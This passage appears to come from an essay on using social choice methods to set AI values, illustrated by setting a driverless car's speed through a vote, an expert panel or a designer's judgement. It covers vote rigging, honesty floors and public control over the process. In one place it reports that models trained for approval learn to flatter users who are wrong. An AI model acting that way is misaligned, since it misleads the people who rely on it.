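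But the trouble there came more from the training method than from consulting people. Outsiders can inspect more when a town publishes its ballot paper, electoral roll and count than when an engineer picks a speed by feel. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) lists this as an advantage of transparent aggregation, since people can see how much weight their values received. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) adds that a designer can cite the known properties of a voting rule as reasons for a machine's decision. These reasons are incomplete, however. A cyclist who asks why the cars are so fast would learn that every voter had equal weight, but not why a commuter's ten minutes should matter more than the quality of the air she breathes.

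A public vote can even make some choices less noticeable. Once newspapers report that the town chose the speed, few people will ask who left the downwind villages off the voter roll.

Conitzer and colleagues expect three benefits from using social choice theory openly: the system would be fairer because more people contribute to it, the feedback would be more accurate on questions of truth, and more people would accept the result. Moving the moral choices could be worthwhile even if the new procedure has moral assumptions of its own, because they are comparing it with an ad hoc one, in which developers combine people's views without thinking about how. These benefits are predictions. Acceptance is probably the easiest to test, by asking people who dislike a machine's behaviour whether they would put up with it if a vote, a panel or an engineer had chosen it.

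### Four ways to set one car's speed

Suppose the engineer has to set one default for all the driverless cars in a town. She could decide alone, appoint a panel of experts, apply a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, or hold a vote.

An engineer who decides alone weighs passengers' time against the air other people breathe, and assumes that her own judgement is good enough to impose. These commitments are few, but nobody knows how many people share them. Seth Baum notes that the people who build AI are disproportionately men from certain backgrounds, so if she thinks her view is ordinary, she may only be comparing it with her colleagues' views.

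A designer who uses a panel of experts has to decide who is an expert. Most people would defer to a transport engineer on fuel consumption, and many to a doctor on what exhaust does to lungs. Fewer would defer to either on how much a commuter's time is worth. Still, unlike voters at a ballot box, a panel can write down its reasons.

The rule for moral uncertainty needs a list of theories, a credence for each, and a common scale. Suppose she has 55% credence that everyone's welfare counts equally and 45% that a car's first duty is to its passengers. Leaving future people aside, the welfare theory ranks the slow setting 100 units ahead, and the passenger theory ranks the fast one 100 units ahead. The slow setting wins by 0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 100 = 10. If one unit on the passenger theory's scale equals two on the welfare theory's, the sum becomes 0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 200 = −35, and the fast setting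 wins. Steingrüber and Kevin Baum point out that a result reached in this way is only as well justified as the rule that produced it. It is also only as well justified as the choice of scale.

If she holds a vote between two settings, the counting is simple, but the choice of who votes can decide the result, as the table above shows.

| Method | Commitments that remain | How widely people share them | Who can see them | Who can change them |
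|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's own view | the weight of time against air; her right to decide | unknown | her colleagues, unless she publishes | she or her employer |
| Expert panel | who is an expert; how members settle disagreements | widely on facts, less on values | anyone, if the panel gives its reasons | whoever appoints the panel |
| Rule for moral uncertainty | which theories; credences; a common scale | specialists disagree | anyone, if she publishes the numbers, but few could follow them | whoever sets the numbers |
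| Public vote | who votes; the question; the count | equal votes widely, the boundary less so | anyone, if the town publishes the rules | voters, if someone must hold another vote |

The vote involves more commitments than the engineer's own decision, but more people share them, and people outside the company may be able to change the result. The second gain depends on the "if" condition in the last cell, because a company that polls the town only once gives people no more control than an engineer who correctly guesses their views.

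The best choice also depends on what worries the engineer. If she fears a factual mistake about lungs, the panel is better than the vote. If she fears that people will feel she had no right to decide for them, publishing her credences will not help much.

### Rigging the result

The comparison assumes that whoever runs the vote is trying to find out what people think. Seth Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) examines what happens if they are not. Baum defines manipulation broadly, as any action that alters society's aggregate values to suit the person acting.

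Designers can do this when they set up the procedure. A manufacturer that wanted fast cars could give standing only to car owners. It could measure their views with a loaded question, such as whether their car should make them late for work. It could also exploit the aggregation rule. Suppose nine of fifteen voters want the slow setting and six want the fast one. The manufacturer divides them into three districts of five, each with one vote. If it puts five slow voters in one district and three fast voters and two slow voters in each of the others, fast wins by two districts to one.

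A designer can also get the result she wants without tricks. Several ways of counting are respectable, so she can work out which one gives that result and then defend it on principle. The hospital could have done this with its three voting rules, and nobody could have detected it from the rule alone. Requiring designers to choose the rule before seeing the ballots would make this harder, but a designer who can predict the ballots could still do it.

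Other people can change the society the procedure measures without changing the procedure itself. They can tell rivals the wrong date for a vote, spread disinformation, or force a minority to assimilate. In Seth Baum's most extreme example, one country builds a superintelligence that will follow the values of everyone alive, and a better-armed country kills the first country's people so that the machine will follow its own people's values instead. He also thinks past killings already bias any count of the living. Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations, and without genocide they would make up a much larger share of humanity. A machine that gave each living person one vote would therefore give less weight to the future than it otherwise might.

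Seth Baum wrote that few AI systems of this kind were in use outside research. That may understate the problem, since a chatbot that learns from its users, as Tay did, also combines their views.

On Seth Baum's definition, some manipulation is good, so designers should not simply prevent all of it. The campaign for women's suffrage counts as manipulation because it altered society's aggregate values to suit the campaigners, and teaching ethics counts too. He suggests three ways to tell good manipulation from bad. One can ask whether the existing collective process supports the change, whether the change improves how the process handles standing, measurement or aggregation, or whether an ethical theory that does not rely on collective choice approves of it.

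Asking the existing process gives poor answers when the process itself is at fault. As long as an all-male electorate opposed women's suffrage, the campaign for it would have failed that test. Saying that the campaign improved the electorate requires a view of who ought to be in it. Even murder need not break the procedure's rules. If only living adults have standing, the procedure can follow its rules just as faithfully after some of them are killed. A democracy's laws would condemn the killing, but a dictatorship's laws come from no collective process, so there only an independent ethical theory would condemn it. Anyone who criticizes a vote as rigged is therefore appealing to a standard that the vote did not supply.

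The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which Seth Baum directs, illustrates the danger with a ballot paper from the 1938 referendum on Nazi Germany's annexation of Austria, on which the circle for "yes" is much larger than the one for "no". Baum fears that uncritical enthusiasm for public input would give AI companies similar cover. He thinks a dishonest designer can misuse any other ethical framework too, and that somebody could influence a machine that maximises happiness by changing how much happiness beings can feel. But changing people's opinions would influence a machine only if it follows those opinions.

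### Limits that no vote may cross

One response is to exempt some things from any vote. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, want AI systems to be competent within fixed constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They call this a floor, above which systems may adapt to people's languages, customs and many of their values. Their main evidence is that people reward flattering answers, so models trained for approval learn to agree with users who are wrong, although most users say they want the truth.

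The floor would stop the hospital's chatbot from promising every patient a full recovery, even if all 23 people voted for it. It helps less in choosing among the three replies the hospital was considering. Kazeev and Phan consider it dishonest for a system to omit things strategically to win approval, but they let it choose what to emphasize and the order in which it reveals things, as an honest clinician would. Referring a frightened patient to a doctor without mentioning the odds could count as either a dishonest omission or an acceptable choice of emphasis.

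The constraints can also conflict. European law sometimes requires search engines to omit true information about a person, which Kazeev and Phan regard as a form of strategic incompleteness. They say developers should comply as narrowly as the law allows and disclose that they have done so. Where a law requires a model to state something false, the developer must obey or leave the market. They also concede that the standard of honesty cannot be absolute, because users would abandon an assistant that refused to write a sales pitch. The standard should be higher than the surrounding society's and should become stricter as institutions allow.

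Calibration tests can show whether a model is accurate, but not that accuracy should override comfort. Kazeev and Phan argue that people aspire to accuracy when they think about what kind of AI they want. That may well be true, but relying on it means trusting what people say on reflection over what they reward in the moment, which is the same choice about what to measure as in the case of the fast-driving environmentalist.

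Other limits would be harder to agree on. In an earlier paper, Seth Baum imagines one person who thinks heavy pollution should be forbidden whatever the benefit, and another who thinks nobody should ever be denied the right to drive as they like. Each would want their own conviction to be exempt from a vote, but a car cannot comply with both.

### Dividing the work between experts and the public

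Hybrid procedures divide the work between experts and the public. Steingrüber and Kevin Baum break the task into identifying the reasons that bear on a decision, judging how strong they are, and combining them into a verdict. Experts and the public could take different steps or work on the same step together. They could also take different cases, with doctors deciding how a chatbot discusses drug doses and the public deciding how it discusses politics.

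For the car, experts might list the effects of speed on lungs, fuel and journey times, and the town might then vote on how much each matters. This relies on the experts where their authority is least in doubt. But somebody must still decide which questions go to the experts and which to the town, and the answer is not always obvious. For example, who judges noise that wakes a child could depend on whether it counts as a harm to health or a nuisance.

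Seth Baum suggests a different hybrid, in which a machine mainly maximises total welfare and follows society's views wherever doing so would not significantly reduce that welfare. In the case with passengers and residents, the fast setting won the vote, although it leaves people 100 units worse off overall. Someone has to decide whether 100 units is significant before the town can know whether its vote will stand. A designer who sets a low threshold is applying utilitarianism in most cases, while one who sets a high threshold leaves the residents with little protection.

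### Power over the process

Mushkani argues that a system can offer varied answers, or learn from varied people, without giving those people control over its categories, its evidence or how it combines their views. Publishing the details does not give them that control. Roadside residents could know exactly how much weight a carmaker gave to their air quality and still be unable to change it. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik ask for assumptions that are explicit, open to scrutiny and open to revision, but disclosure alone only makes them explicit.

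Ovadya and colleagues (2025), according to Mushkani, distinguish advisory input from processes that bind a developer, processes that people can initiate, and processes that govern how decisions are made. In the town, the carmaker might treat the poll as advice or have to obey the result. Residents might also be able to demand a new vote when traffic gets worse. In the strongest form, they could change who votes and how the carmaker counts the answers. The exercises by OpenAI and Anthropic were advisory, since both companies could decline what people asked for.

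Binding power over the rules most helps the people who, under the other methods, must wait for a company to change its mind. It would also limit one kind of manipulation, because a carmaker could not keep choosing rules that suit it if residents could replace them. But somebody has to choose the first electorate, and a majority with power over the rules could use it to remove the roadside residents from the electoral roll.

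Fixed limits could prevent that, but they also limit the public's power. If the town may change every rule, it may repeal the protection for residents, but if the protection is fixed, whoever wrote it still governs part of the process. Constitutions handle this by making some clauses very hard to amend, which settles who wins in practice but doesn't show that the people who wrote them were right.

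### Several machines in place of one

The last response is to accept more than one answer. Conitzer and colleagues compare the situation to friends who cannot agree on a restaurant and do better to split up than to make a minority eat somewhere it dislikes. Developers could group people beforehand, for instance by country, or collect everyone's answers and then group people who think alike. A group that felt badly served could also pool its money and build its own system.

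Giving different groups separate systems suits private matters such as a phone's picture filter, and it makes coercion less likely if people can really switch. But grouping people by country gives a dissident the government's majority view, while grouping them by their answers may cut them off from neighbours who disagree. Conitzer and colleagues mention the danger of dividing people unnecessarily. They add that some institutions need a single system, and that separate systems with different goals might conflict.

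Kazeev and Phan argue that a developer could now train one model to share the values of a Silicon Valley techno-optimist and another to share those of a devout traditionalist, but should do neither. They would let systems differ only above the floor. A supporter of personal systems could accept such a floor and still want wide variety, but users would not have chosen the floor themselves.

Separate systems solve less for cars, because a passenger who chooses a fast car also imposes that choice on everyone on the pavement. Letting each town set its own speed would at least give the people on the pavement a vote. Cars could change their setting when they crossed into another town, but villages downwind of a fast town could not keep out its exhaust by choosing a lower speed for themselves.
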